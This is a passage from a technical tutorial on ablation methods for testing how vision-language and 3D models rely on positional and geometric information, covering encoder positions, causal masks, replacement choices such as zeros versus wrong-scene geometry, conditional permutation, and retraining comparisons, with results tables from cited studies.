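| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

Three of the four models clearly relied on position from the encoder. The drops in score may overstate this reliance, because the new tokens still encode a position. All three items are now marked as being in the middle, which contradicts their order in the sequence and is unlike anything in training. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.19 on objects, well below chance, which suggests that the edit did more than remove information.

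Some accuracy remained after the edit. The team then copied the squares' tokens from one picture into another at each layer of Qwen2-VL-7B's language model. In the middle layers, roughly 11 to 20, this changed the answer to match the copied order. The language model had built its own ordering, which it could only have got from the sequence. It therefore has two routes to the same fact, and normally relies mainly on the one from the encoder.

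The routes appear to differ in two other models, so a tester can't assume they are the same everywhere. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging the strips at the input to the language model had no effect, but exchanging them from layer 1 onward flipped the answer. This model also feeds features from inside the vision encoder directly into its early language layers, and the input-level edit left that route unchanged. In Pixtral-12B, it seemed that the encoder contributed little and the language model constructed the order itself. Removing position from Pixtral's tokens raised its score on shapes.

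Coloured squares differ greatly from ordinary photographs, so Cui and colleagues also strengthened the position signal in the tokens of natural images. At one fixed strength, this corrected 27% of Gemma's earlier mistakes and 43% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 8% and 13% when they strengthened random directions. They had chosen that strength using the same mistakes, but on held-out mistakes, strengthening the position signal still corrected 5 to 29 percentage points more than strengthening random directions. The encoder's position signal therefore matters in photographs too, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

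### Ablating the vision encoder and the language model separately

Another way to compare the two routes is to leave the tokens unchanged and alter the position encodings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, did this in several models by setting the position numbers to zero or shuffling them. The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent. The ranges cover both methods, and the last column is for questions about objects' attributes, which don't need position.

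| Positions destroyed | What'sUp | COCO-QA | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 | 91 |
| Height and width in the vision encoder | 9–10 | 35–44 | 83–86 |
| Height and width in the language model | 81–85 | 77–80 | 91 |
| All positions in the language model | 0–3 | 0–1 | 0–2 |

Spatial accuracy collapsed after removing positions from the encoder, but fell only modestly after removing height and width coordinates from the language model. Accuracy on the attribute questions, which serve as a control, fell by at most 8 points in the encoder ablation, so the model could still recognise things.

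They also show that the bottom row does not measure reliance on geometry. Destroying all positions in the language model scrambles the order of the words in the question, so the model can no longer answer anything. A tester with only the spatial columns might have mistaken this failure for a very heavy reliance on geometry.

With the encoder's positions scrambled, the model scored 9% to 10% on What'sUp, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four relations. So it probably wasn't just guessing for lack of information. The scrambled encoder may produce features that mislead the language model about the layout, or that disrupt its answers in some other way.

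Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial understanding depends mainly on the vision encoder's positions. That is right for the questions in the table, which ask for coarse relations such as left or under. A model can answer these with positional information too rough for drawing a box around an object. But the conclusion would be wrong for tasks that need exact locations. Qwen3-VL-2B lost 64 points at locating described objects when Liu and colleagues gave all its image patches the same coordinates in the language model.

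The closest comparison with LLaVA-1.5 in the same study is LLaVA-OneVision, which also combines learned positions in the encoder with ordinary rotary encoding in the language model. Its score on What'sUp fell from 98.7% to 12.3% when the researchers shuffled the encoder's positions, but only to 97.7% when they shuffled positions in the language model. The researchers describe the language-model shuffle as changing only the positions of text tokens, so it isn't a repeat of the LLaVA shuffle, and the results support numbered tokens less strongly than they appear to.

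### Depth from a flat picture

Information about depth can reach the answer without a depth map, for example through an object's height in the image. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled only the height positions in LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, the model answered 95% of left-right questions correctly, but only 44% of those where the answer was "front" and 40% of those where it was "behind". Shuffling only the width positions cut the left-right scores to between 52% and 59% and left the front and behind scores at 69% and 78%. The model appears to have inferred depth largely from height.

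The paper makes the same claim for Qwen2.5-VL, but the figures don't support such a clean division. Setting the width positions to zero lowered that model's front and behind scores to 26% and 39%, below the 29% and 63% it scored without the height positions.

Objects of familiar size and objects that partly hide others also give clues to depth. A model that loses its depth map, or the features from a geometry encoder, can still use all of these clues.

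### How causal attention reveals order

Position encodings aren't the only source of order inside a language model. Attention ignores order only if every token can attend to every other, and most language models don't allow that. They use a causal mask, which lets each token attend to itself and to earlier tokens only. The mask by itself is enough to reveal a token's place. Suppose that the sequence begins with a fixed start marker, and that the token in place n attends equally to everything it can see. Then

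output(n) = (start marker + the other n − 1 visible vectors) / n

The marker's share of the output is 1/n, which shrinks along the sequence, and a later layer can work out the position n from it. So position can still reach the answer through the mask if only the position encoding is scrambled.

Cheng and colleagues separated the two in an experiment about answer options. VLMs sometimes change their answer when someone lists the same options in a different order, and the team wanted to know why. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 75 questions with four options each, in all 24 possible orders. The model's position numbers either followed the order of the list, as usual, or belonged to the option, so that "red" got the same numbers wherever it appeared. In the same way, the mask followed either the order of the list or a fixed order of the options. This gives a two-by-two design:

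| Position numbers | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the list | Follows the list | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| Fixed | Follows the list | 20.0 | 28.7 |
| Follow the list | Fixed | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 96.0 | 32.4 |

Fixing only the position numbers or only the mask made the model less consistent, so someone who had tried just one might have decided that it wasn't the cause. Fixing both showed that together they accounted for nearly all of the sensitivity. With both fixed, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 also gave the same answer in all orders for 94.6% of questions.

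Accuracy fell in all three altered conditions. Changing only the numbers or only the mask makes them imply different orders, and the resulting drop may come from that mismatch, which training never included. Accuracy was still 6.5 points below normal in the altered condition where the two matched.

The last few inconsistent answers came at least partly from rounding. In a related design that blocked attention between the options, consistency rose from 93.3% to 100% when the team used more precise arithmetic. A few answers can therefore change merely because the computer added the same numbers in a different order.

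The experiment moved lines of text, but the design carries over to image patches:

| | Mask follows the original patch order | Mask follows the shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| **Position numbers follow the original order** | Intact model | Only the mask's order is lost |
| **Position numbers follow the shuffled order** | Only the encoding's positions are lost | The LLaVA shuffle |

*Random Wins All* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 under a version of the top right cell, putting the image tokens in a new random order at every layer while each token kept its own position encoding. Scores improved on every benchmark tested. Evidently, a model can learn to do without the order in the mask when the encoding still supplies position. Because this model was trained with shuffling, the result doesn't show how the released model would perform with shuffled tokens.

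All four cells leave the vision encoder's positions intact. Finding no change anywhere in the table therefore rules out reliance on order in the language model for those questions, but the multimodal model could still be using position through the vision encoder.

### Order and local shape in point clouds

Point clouds have no natural order, so a model that reads them as sequences needs one imposed, and that order can carry geometric information. Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Point Clouds as Sequences* with PointNTP, a model that classifies scanned objects. PointNTP groups the points into small patches and subtracts each patch's centre from its points, which preserves the patch's local shape but removes its location. It then orders the patches along a Hilbert curve, a path through space that keeps neighbours in the sequence close together in 3D. Finally, it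 encodes position explicitly, both by adding a vector computed from each patch's centre and by applying three-dimensional rotary encoding.

The team trained separate versions without some of these parts. The columns give accuracy in percent on three versions of the ScanObjectNN test, of which the last is the hardest:

| Version | OBJ_BG | OBJ_ONLY | PB_T50_RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 93.8 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
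| No explicit positions | 91.6 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Random order of patches | 88.5 | 89.5 | 82.9 |

Without any explicit positions, the model lost only 0.9 to 2.2 points. Yao and colleagues note that the coordinates within each patch, the order along the curve and the causal mask still supplied clues to position. Local shape alone can suggest where a patch is, since one containing the end of a chair leg is probably near the floor.

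A random order lowered the score more, by 3.1 to 6.4 points, although the model kept its explicit positions. Part of this drop came from worse training, because PointNTP learns by predicting the next patch and a random sequence gives it much less to predict. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much order helps the model locate patches. Both comparisons measure how much positional information helps in classifying a single object, which is much easier than answering questions about a room. They still show that deleting the coordinates from a 3D model's input does not necessarily remove the geometry.

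### An early case: what an object is suggests where it is

Rösch and Libovický encountered the problem of redundant routes in LXMERT, which predates the current generation of VLMs. An object detector finds 36 objects in the image, and for each one LXMERT receives a feature vector and the corners of its bounding box, rather than image patches. Because the coordinates are a separate input, the model looks ideal for ablation.

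Rösch and Libovický trained versions of the model with no coordinates, with only the centre of each box, with the full box, and with the box plus an estimate of depth. They then trained classifiers to judge from the model's internal states how pairs of objects were arranged. The classifiers were right 80.0% of the time on average when the model had no coordinates, compared with 88.7% when it had boxes. Skies are usually at the top of a picture and shoes at the bottom, so the features that identify an object also suggest its place. These features were much more useful for height than for left and right, since without coordinates the classifiers identified the lower of two objects 84.1% of the time but the one further left only 65.0%.

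Coordinates made little difference to LXMERT's accuracy on GQA. It scored 58.1% without them, 59.4% with centres and 59.0% with boxes. Adding depth to the boxes raised the score on questions with depth words from 49.4% to 50.0%, a gain of about eight questions. The score on questions about height rose by the same amount. The researchers suggest that depth served as a clue to height, the reverse of the shortcut in LLaVA-OneVision.

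They also tested whether LXMERT could detect captions with the wrong position word, such as "foreground" instead of "background". It rejected fewer than 2% of them. After extra training on such swaps it rejected about 79%, but the version with no coordinates rejected 78.1%. The objects' features may have been enough to detect the swaps, or the altered captions may have sounded odd. The test contained only wrong captions, so a model that had become more likely to reject any caption with a position word would also have done well. The training didn't improve the best GQA score. Rösch and Libovický concluded, as Liao and colleagues later did, that a successful probe doesn't guarantee that a model can use the information.

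### Drawing the routes and choosing where to cut

These cases suggest a procedure that a tester can follow before running any ablation.

1. **Write down the fact that the question asks for.** For the chairs, this is which one is nearer the door. A question about left and right may need only a rough position, while a question in metres needs much more.
2. **List everything in the input that could supply that fact.** The room has its coordinates and its photograph. If the program that wrote the list sorted the objects by distance from the door, the order of the list gives the answer too.
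3. **Trace each item through the code to the answer.** The places to check are the vision encoder's position encoding, any features that bypass the main input to the language model, the language model's own position numbers, its mask, and the method that turns 3D data into a sequence. The result is a diagram with an arrow for each route.
4. **Mark which arrows the planned ablation cuts.** Changes to the order of tokens and changes to the numbers inside them are different interventions, and *TIVS* (2026), a study of frozen models, keeps them apart for this reason.
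5. **Check the cut.** A probe for position, run before and after, can reveal that the information is still there. Questions that don't need position show whether the ablation has broken something else.

For a VLM that reads a single image, the fourth step might look like this:

| Intervention | Position from the encoder | Order in the language model | Depth cues in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
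| Shuffle the tokens after the encoder | Stays with each token | Cut | Mostly intact |
| Scramble the encoder's positions | Cut | Intact | Height damaged, size intact |
| Scramble the language model's position numbers for image tokens | Intact | Mask remains | Mostly intact |
| Shuffle the image patches before the encoder | Wrong for each patch | Wrong for each patch | Largely destroyed |
| Remove a separate depth map | Intact | Intact | Intact |

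Where to disrupt positional information depends on the claim. To test whether the language model uses token order, a tester should shuffle the tokens after the encoder, as Qi and colleagues did. To test whether the full model uses the picture's layout at all, the tester has to disrupt the layout before the encoder, where the routes haven't yet divided. Shuffling patches there also breaks up objects, so moving whole objects within the scene is often cleaner. To test whether a depth map adds anything to the picture, the tester should leave the picture unchanged, though the result then concerns only what the map adds.

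When no single cut covers all the routes, the tester has to make several, separately and together. For two routes A and B,

interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

Suppose that shuffling the coordinates in the room doesn't change the model's score, hiding the photograph lowers it by 5 points, and doing both lowers it by 30. The interaction is 25 points, which means that the model could use each route to compensate for losing the other. The coordinates therefore mattered a good deal, although shuffling them alone had no effect on the score.

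The interaction can also be negative. On the hardest test in the PointNTP study, removing the centre vectors lowered the score by 1.4 points, removing the 3D rotary encoding lowered it by 1.5, and removing both lowered it by 1.4. The interaction is −1.5 because neither kind of position helped without the other. The separate drops add up to 2.9 points, about twice what explicit positions contributed.

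## Choosing what to put in place of the geometry

After choosing where to remove the geometry, the tester has to replace it with something, because a model built to read a table of coordinates or a block of geometry tokens can't run without that input. The replacement has effects of its own. Ideally it would remove all the information the real geometry carried, add nothing false and resemble ordinary input, but none of the usual choices does all three.

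| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | Does it misinform? | Distance from training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything in the channel | The number and places of the tokens | Only where zero means something, as in coordinates | Often large |
| Average values | Everything specific to the scene | Whatever is typical of all scenes | Sometimes, if the average favours one answer | Moderate to large |
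| Noise | Fine detail first, then everything | The rough layout, if the noise is weak | Yes, but at random | Grows with the noise |
| Shuffling within an example | Which value belongs to which object, patch or view | The full set of values | Yes | Small for each value, larger for the combination |
| Wrong-scene substitution | Everything specific to the scene | Whatever rooms have in common | Yes, and consistently | Small for the geometry alone, but it no longer fits the image |

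### Zeros and averages

In raw coordinates, zero is a location rather than a neutral value. The door of the invented room is at (0, 0), so zeroing the list moves both chairs and the lamp into the doorway. Likewise, zeroing camera positions represents every photograph as taken from the same spot.

Zero has no such obvious meaning for features from a geometry encoder, but a token of zeros still affects attention. In a standard attention layer without bias terms, its key is also zero, so its score with every query is 0. The softmax, which turns scores into weights, then gives it a weight proportional to e⁰ = 1. A few hundred of these tokens may take a noticeable share of attention from tokens that carry information.

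It also matters where the zeros are inserted. In a model that adds geometry to the image tokens, F = F_V + MLP(F_G), setting F_G to zero still adds MLP(0), which is usually a nonzero constant vector. Setting the MLP's output to zero leaves only the image tokens F_V, which is probably closer to what the tester intended.

An average of real inputs need not look like a real input, although it seems safer because each number in it is typical. Frank and colleagues chose averages for this reason when they removed image regions. In the invented room, the average position is (2.5, 1), and putting every object there is no more realistic than putting them all in the doorway. Feature vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average tends to be short. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a length of 1, but their average has a length of 0.71. If the same average fills every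 patch, the model receives a picture without any variation.

### Noise, shuffled values and other scenes

Noise has to be strong enough to change the answer to the question. Adding random errors of about half a metre to the coordinates in the invented room would almost never change which chair is nearer the door, because the two distances differ by 3.6 metres. A model could rely on the coordinates completely and still score the same. The same noise would often change the answer if the chairs were 2.0 and 2.2 metres away. A tester can make use of this by raising the noise in steps and recording where accuracy starts to fall. With learned features the steps are harder to interpret, because there is no unit such as the metre and strong noise produces vectors unlike any that the encoder would output.

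Shuffling within an example keeps every value realistic, but it leaves the correct answers to some questions unchanged. If the two chairs trade coordinates, the distance between them is still 3.6 metres. The size of the room, the number of objects and the spread of camera positions also stay the same under any shuffle. A random shuffle leaves one item in its original place on average, regardless of the number of items, and with only two items it leaves both in place half the time. Testers can avoid leaving items in place by allowing only permutations that move every item.

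Wrong-scene substitution changes all of these. It supplies the geometry of a different real room, so the walls, furniture and camera path fit together but don't belong to the room in the pictures. Features the two rooms share, such as a typical ceiling height, stay the same. The substituted geometry can also give the right answer by chance. If a question has two equally likely answers, geometry from a random scene will point to the right one about half the time. Many datasets contain several scans of the same room, so researchers must check that the donor scene shows a different one.

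### Two copies of the same signal

A small example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose that a signal g, which is +1 or −1 equally often, is the correct answer to a question. It reaches the model by two routes, and g′ is the copy on the second route. The model answers

sign(w·g + (1 − w)·g′)

where w is the weight on the first route. Since the copies are identical, the intact model is always right. Randomizing a route means replacing its value with +1 or −1 at random. If the sum is exactly zero, the model guesses. Accuracy in percent is then:

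| Intervention | w = 0.9 | w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Zero g | 100 | 100 |
| Randomize g | 50 | 100 |
| Zero g′ | 100 | 100 |
| Randomize g′ | 100 | 50 |
| Zero or randomize both | 50 | 50 |

With w = 0.9, zeroing g leaves 0.1·g′, which is small but has the right sign, so accuracy stays at 100%. Randomizing g gives it the wrong value half the time, and the wrong value outweighs the correct copy, so accuracy falls to 50%. Two testers who chose different replacements could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model relies on g.

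With w = 0.4, neither intervention on g lowers accuracy. If a tester who knows about both routes ablates both, accuracy falls to 50%. Because the model scored 100% with only g′ zeroed, this drop shows that it can answer from g alone. Randomizing only g′ also cuts accuracy to 50%, but that shows the model's reliance on g′, and a tester who hasn't noticed the second route won't try it.

Zeroing tests whether the remaining inputs are enough, while randomizing tests which input the model follows when they disagree. The choice affects the interaction used to check for redundant routes, which is the drop from ablating both routes minus the drops from ablating each alone. With zeros, the interaction is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points, which shows the redundancy. With random values it is 50 − 50 − 0 = 0, at either weight, so the check misses the redundancy even though the two routes carry exactly the same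 information. A test for redundancy should therefore include a replacement that carries no information, not just one that carries false information.

The average works as well as zero here only because the two values of g are equally common. If g were +1 in 80% of examples, its average would be 0.6. With w = 0.9, substituting that average would make the model answer +1 every time, and accuracy would fall to 80%.

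### The objection to shuffling correlated inputs

In most datasets, coordinates and photographs agree, so shuffling the coordinates produces combinations that were absent from the training data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, object to permutation importance for this reason. In their example, a model receives both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score depends on whatever the model predicts for pregnant men.

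*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of that paper, measured the effect on data where the variables' true weights were known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. The first five variables each had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When all the variables were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two were correlated at 0.9, shuffling in random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the ninth as well. Linear models kept the right order because a line fitted to linear data stays accurate in regions without data.

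A simpler simulation explains the problem. It had two correlated variables, and the outcome depended only on the first. Because the variables were correlated, the training points lay along a diagonal, with empty corners on either side. In those corners, the random forest blended predictions from the two ends of the diagonal. Shuffling the irrelevant second variable moved many test points into the corners and changed their predictions, so the variable looked important.

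The objection applies only partly to positional ablation. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the relationship in the data, which they distinguish from a "model audit" that describes how a given trained model behaves. A positional ablation is an audit, so responses to impossible inputs still count as the model's behaviour. In the simulation, the forest did respond to the irrelevant variable in the corners, and a VLM that changes its answer when the coordinates contradict the photograph does respond to the coordinates. But testers usually want to know how the model treats ordinary inputs, and its behaviour on impossible ones may be a poor guide to that.

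### Conditional permutation and its cost

The standard reply is conditional permutation, which Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, developed after finding that ordinary permutation favours correlated variables. Instead of drawing the replacement from all the values in the dataset, the tester draws it from values that are plausible given the other inputs:

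g_new ~ p(g | all other inputs)

In the invented room, an unrestricted shuffle can put the door in the middle of the floor. Swapping only the two chairs gives a room that could easily exist and still reverses the answer the coordinates imply. The swapped positions are plausible given the rest of the list, but not given the photograph.

Chamma and Engemann (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, report that the conditional method controls false positives accurately where ordinary permutation doesn't, and that it works well with deep networks. The method needs a good model of which values are plausible. A common shortcut predicts the variable from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this too can produce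 impossible values. With coordinates, a chair predicted to stand near a wall might receive an error from a chair in the middle of another room and end up outside the building. They instead convert each variable to a normal distribution, shuffle the errors, and convert it back, which keeps each variable within its observed range. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between variables.

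Conditional permutation also makes correlated inputs look less important than they are to the model. For a linear model, ordinary permutation gives a variable with weight β an importance proportional to β² times its variance. Conditional permutation uses only the variance that remains once the other variables are known. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance remains, so the measured importance falls by about four fifths even though the model's weight on the variable hasn't changed. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and find that the most reliable check is to remove or permute the correlated pair together and retrain. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider the underestimate as serious as the extrapolation and propose adding up the effects of many small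 changes, each of which stays close to real data.

In the two-route example, the only plausible value of g given g′ is the one it already has. Conditional permutation therefore changes nothing, and the estimated reliance on g is zero even when w = 0.9.

The same problem arises with geometry encoders. The images fully determine their features, so strict conditional permutation would put the same features back. This method makes more sense for channels that add information to the images, such as depth from a sensor, but the tester would still have to model a whole depth map given a photograph.

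A practical compromise is to condition on less. *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, by Debeer and Strobl (2020), describes a threshold that moves the measure between its conditional and ordinary versions. For a VLM, the tester might take replacement geometry from another kitchen of similar size with the same number of frames. Closer matching makes the input more plausible but also leaves more of the right answers unchanged.

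### GT-VLM: zeros cost more than another scene

The best-documented comparison of replacements is in Xun and colleagues' tests of GT-VLM. They replaced the geometry after the model had assembled its input, so the images, text, position numbers and sequence length stayed the same. Each of the 288 test scenes received geometry from one other scene with the same number of frames and grid size. The team grouped repeated scans of the same scene so that no scene could receive geometry from another scan of itself.

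All conditions used the same 5,130 questions from VSI-Bench, on which the intact model scored 67.42. The table gives the score after each replacement, with the drop and its 95% interval in points.

| Geometry replaced | From another scene | With zeros |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.52; drop 3.90 (2.69 to 5.08) | 58.54; drop 8.88 (7.30 to 10.53) |
| Local patches only | 66.60; drop 0.82 (0.23 to 1.33) | 61.11; drop 6.31 (4.89 to 7.54) |
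| Camera and register tokens only | 63.28; drop 4.14 (2.88 to 5.21) | 63.29; drop 4.13 (2.85 to 5.33) |

The register tokens are 16 vectors per frame that, together with one camera token, describe the scene as a whole. The team computed paired intervals by resampling the scenes 2,000 times and comparing the conditions on the same scenes each time. The intervals account for variation in which scenes are in the test, but not for variation in which donor each scene received, because that assignment was fixed. They also apply to only a single trained model.

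Zeroing the local patches lowers the score far more than replacing them with patches from the wrong room, which lowers it by only 0.82 points. If the model depended heavily on the details of the local geometry, the wrong room's details should have hurt much more. The larger drop from zeros therefore probably comes mostly from the zeros themselves. Zeroing the local patches also affects many tokens, because an encoder grid of 32 by 32 patches gives GT-VLM 256 local tokens per frame, compared with 17 camera and register tokens. For those 17, the two replacements lower the score by the same amount, as expected if the model used their content and wasn't greatly disturbed by either replacement. However, two different disturbances of equal size would produce the same result.

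The results by type of question support this reading:

| Question | Intact score | Drop, another scene | Drop, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction | 79.99 | 9.44 | 15.79 |
| Room size | 69.72 | 6.07 | 6.00 |
| Route planning | 50.00 | 5.15 | 9.79 |
| Absolute distance | 49.39 | 4.98 | 6.27 |
| Order of appearance | 77.83 | 2.43 | 10.52 |
| Counting objects | 73.19 | 2.00 | 15.17 |
| Relative distance | 66.62 | 1.27 | 5.77 |
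| Object size | 72.63 | −0.12 | 1.70 |

Geometry from another scene did the most damage to questions about direction, where damage would be expected. Zeros damaged counting nearly as much as direction. Geometry can help with counting by showing that two frames contain the same chair, but if that explained the damage, geometry from another scene should also have caused serious errors, and it lowered the counting score by only 2 points. Counting and order of appearance together account for just over half of the extra drop from zeros compared with geometry from another scene. Zeroing therefore seems to have damaged the model's processing of the video in general.

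Xun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They take the wrong-scene result as evidence that the model uses scene-specific geometry, and say that zeros cause a stronger distribution shift. That seems right, but the 3.90-point drop is still not a clean measure of what the geometry contributes, since the donor rooms may have misled the model on some questions and accidentally helped on others. With the wrong scene's geometry, the model scored 63.52, close to the 63.34 that the same base model reached when trained without geometry. With zeros, it scored well below that.

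The separate drops also don't sum to the drop from replacing everything. Replacing only the camera and register tokens lowered the score by 4.14 points, and replacing everything lowered it by 3.90, so once those scene-wide tokens were wrong, making the patches wrong as well didn't lower the score further. This may be because a partial replacement makes the two kinds of geometry contradict each other, while a complete one gives the model a consistent room.

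### GeoReader: shuffled poses cost more than zeros

The order reverses in GeoReader, the model by Li and colleagues. The team tested a version built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the 1,050 questions of MindCube-Tiny, which show a scene in several photographs and ask, for instance, what lies to the right of someone facing the same way as the first camera. For each photograph, the model received one geometry token computed from the camera's position and direction, which the team took from the dataset's annotations to avoid estimation errors.

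| Geometry | Correct answers of 1,050 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 937 | 89.2 |
| Zeroed | 811 | 77.2 |
| Poses shuffled across views | 663 | 63.1 |

Zeroing lowered the score by 12.0 points and shuffling lowered it by 26.1. Both drops are far too large to be sampling error on 1,050 questions, although the shuffle used only one random seed.

"Zeroed" means something much gentler here than in GT-VLM. Each geometry token is the sum of two parts:

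token = B + s·P(Z)

B is a learned placeholder vector, Z is the encoded camera pose, P is a small learned map, and s is a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the question. The ablation removed the pose term and kept B, so the model received a learned vector instead of zeros. Li and colleagues also started training with P set to zero, so the first geometry tokens the model received were B alone. The design also uses B alone to mark geometry as absent. The distribution shift should therefore be fairly small.

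The shuffle instead supplied false information in a normal form. The team permuted the raw poses among the photographs so that no photograph kept its own, then computed the geometry tokens as usual. Suppose the camera turned 90 degrees to the right between two photographs. The model describes poses relative to the first view, so swapping the two poses makes the tokens describe a turn to the left. A model that relies on those tokens will place the contents of the second photograph on the wrong side.

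The score after shuffling was below the 68.6% that the same base model reached when trained on the same questions without geometry, so false poses were apparently worse than none. (Similar interventions on another model, 3DThinker, had almost no effect.)

### How either order can arise

It helps to split each drop into parts, although they may not add up exactly in a real model:

drop with zeros ≈ I + S₀

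drop with false geometry ≈ I + S₁ + M

I is the loss of correct information, S₀ and S₁ are the damage from unfamiliar input under zeros and false geometry respectively, and M is the damage from false information. If zeros are very unfamiliar and the model gives little weight to the false geometry, S₀ is the largest extra term and zeros hurt performance more. If zeros are familiar and the model relies on the geometry it is given, M dominates and false geometry hurts more. S₀ exceeded S₁ + M by 5.0 points in GT-VLM but was 14.1 points smaller in GeoReader.

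The size of each part can't be calculated from these differences, because there are four unknowns and only two measurements. I also differs slightly between the two lines, because a shuffle or another scene leaves some correct information behind. The reversal can't be attributed to the models alone, because the benchmarks and the replacement geometry also differ. VSI-Bench uses 32 frames from a video, in which neighbouring frames overlap and the images contain much information about how the camera moved. MindCube-Tiny has a few separate views, so a model has fewer clues for correcting a wrong pose. A wrong room, whose shapes don't match the pictures, may also be easier for a model to discount than a plausible camera turn in the wrong direction.

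Checking whether the answers follow the false geometry can distinguish misinformation from general disruption. In the turning example, a misinformed model will name the object on the side that the shuffled poses imply, while a disrupted model will spread its errors over all the wrong options. This check requires questions whose answers a program can compute from the geometry, which is another reason to prefer the swapped chairs to an arbitrary shuffle.

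For most purposes a tester should run at least one replacement that misinforms and one that is merely blank, and the combination is more informative than either:

- If both lower the score on questions that need geometry and neither does on the others, the model very probably relies on the channel.
- If only the blank lowers the score, the likely cause is distribution shift, especially when questions that don't need geometry suffer too.
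- If only the false geometry lowers it, the model follows the channel but has another route to the answer, as in the two-route example with w = 0.9.

### Replacing the same number of random tokens

Some of the damage from an ablation may come simply from altering many tokens, regardless of which ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, a study of whether a VLM must be able to locate two objects precisely to say how they are arranged. In 614 photographs from What'sUp, they replaced the image tokens that overlapped one of the objects with an average image token, computed over the ImageNet validation set. They did this just before the tokens entered the language model, hoping to remove what was specific to the image while keeping the statistics of ordinary tokens.

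As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random places in the image and averaged the results over three random draws. The model then either drew a box around an object or chose one of four relations. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent. The box score is the success rate averaged over a lenient, a medium and a strict criterion.

| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Box around target | Relation |
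|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.53 | 96.11 |
| Target object | 4.23 | 19.60 | 94.79 |
| Same number at random | 4.23 | 84.35 | 95.38 |
| Target and a margin of one token | 6.71 | 2.55 | 89.74 |
| Same number at random | 6.71 | 83.29 | 94.51 |

For the boxes, the control shows that the drop depended on which tokens were replaced. Replacing the target's tokens lowered the score by 65 points, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 0.2. The box around the other object hardly changed, so the model could still do the task.

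The random-token control matters more for the relations, because without it a small drop in accuracy could be mistaken for a real effect. Replacing the target's tokens lowered accuracy by 1.32 points and replacing random tokens lowered it by 0.73, a difference too small to interpret on 614 photographs. Replacing the tokens of the reference object, the one that the target is "left of" or "behind", lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, less than the 1.08 for random tokens. The target's tokens clearly mattered more than random ones only with the added margin, when replacing them lowered accuracy by 6.37 points, compared with 1.60 for random tokens.

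Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't need precise boxes to judge relations and relies on the rough layout around the objects. The Qwen2.5-VL results fit that conclusion well. They also fit Cui and colleagues' finding that, in the related Qwen2-VL, the background beside an object carried information about its place. The LLaVA-1.5-7B results don't add support, because even with all tokens intact the model chose the right relation in only 24.82% of the photographs, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

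A tester can adapt the control to a geometry channel, but random image tokens carry information of their own, so they are not an ideal comparison for geometry tokens. For a model like GT-VLM, a closer control would keep the correct geometry and insert an equal number of zero tokens beside it. This lengthens the sequence, which is itself a small distribution shift, but removes no information, so any drop in performance must come from the added tokens.

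## Comparing with a model trained without the geometry

Ablations at test time measure how much a trained model relies on the geometry, which matters to someone who already has the model. A developer deciding whether the next model needs a depth sensor or a geometry encoder wants to know how well a model trained without the geometry would perform, which requires another training run.

### Why reliance and benefit differ

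Suppose a model trains on thousands of invented rooms, each with a photograph and a list of coordinates. Comparing coordinates is easier than judging distances in a photograph, so the model learns to use the list. Its training errors are then small, so further training does little to teach it the harder method. It scores 80%, but 55% when a tester shuffles the coordinates. A second model, trained on the photographs alone, has to learn the harder method and scores 78%. The first model's reliance on the list is 25 points, but the benefit of the list is only 2 points.

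Let G be the score with geometry, A the same model's score after the ablation, and N the score of a model trained without geometry. Reliance is G − A and benefit is G − N, so

reliance − benefit = N − A

This difference compares a model trained without the geometry with one trained with it and then tested without it. In the example, it is 78 − 55 = 23 points. It can be negative if training with geometry taught the model something that still helps when the geometry is removed.

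Retraining as a test of importance goes back to Sara Hooker (not the Hooker who criticised permutation) and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They were testing methods meant to show which pixels matter to an image classifier. In their procedure, called remove and retrain, they replaced the supposedly important pixels with an average colour in both the training and the test images, trained a new classifier, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new classifier has trained on altered images, a drop reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a retrained classifier still got about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

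The team acknowledged that the retrained classifier is a different model from the one under study. It may have learned a way to get the answer that the original never used. This is a serious problem for explaining the original model, but not for deciding whether to build the next one with the same input.

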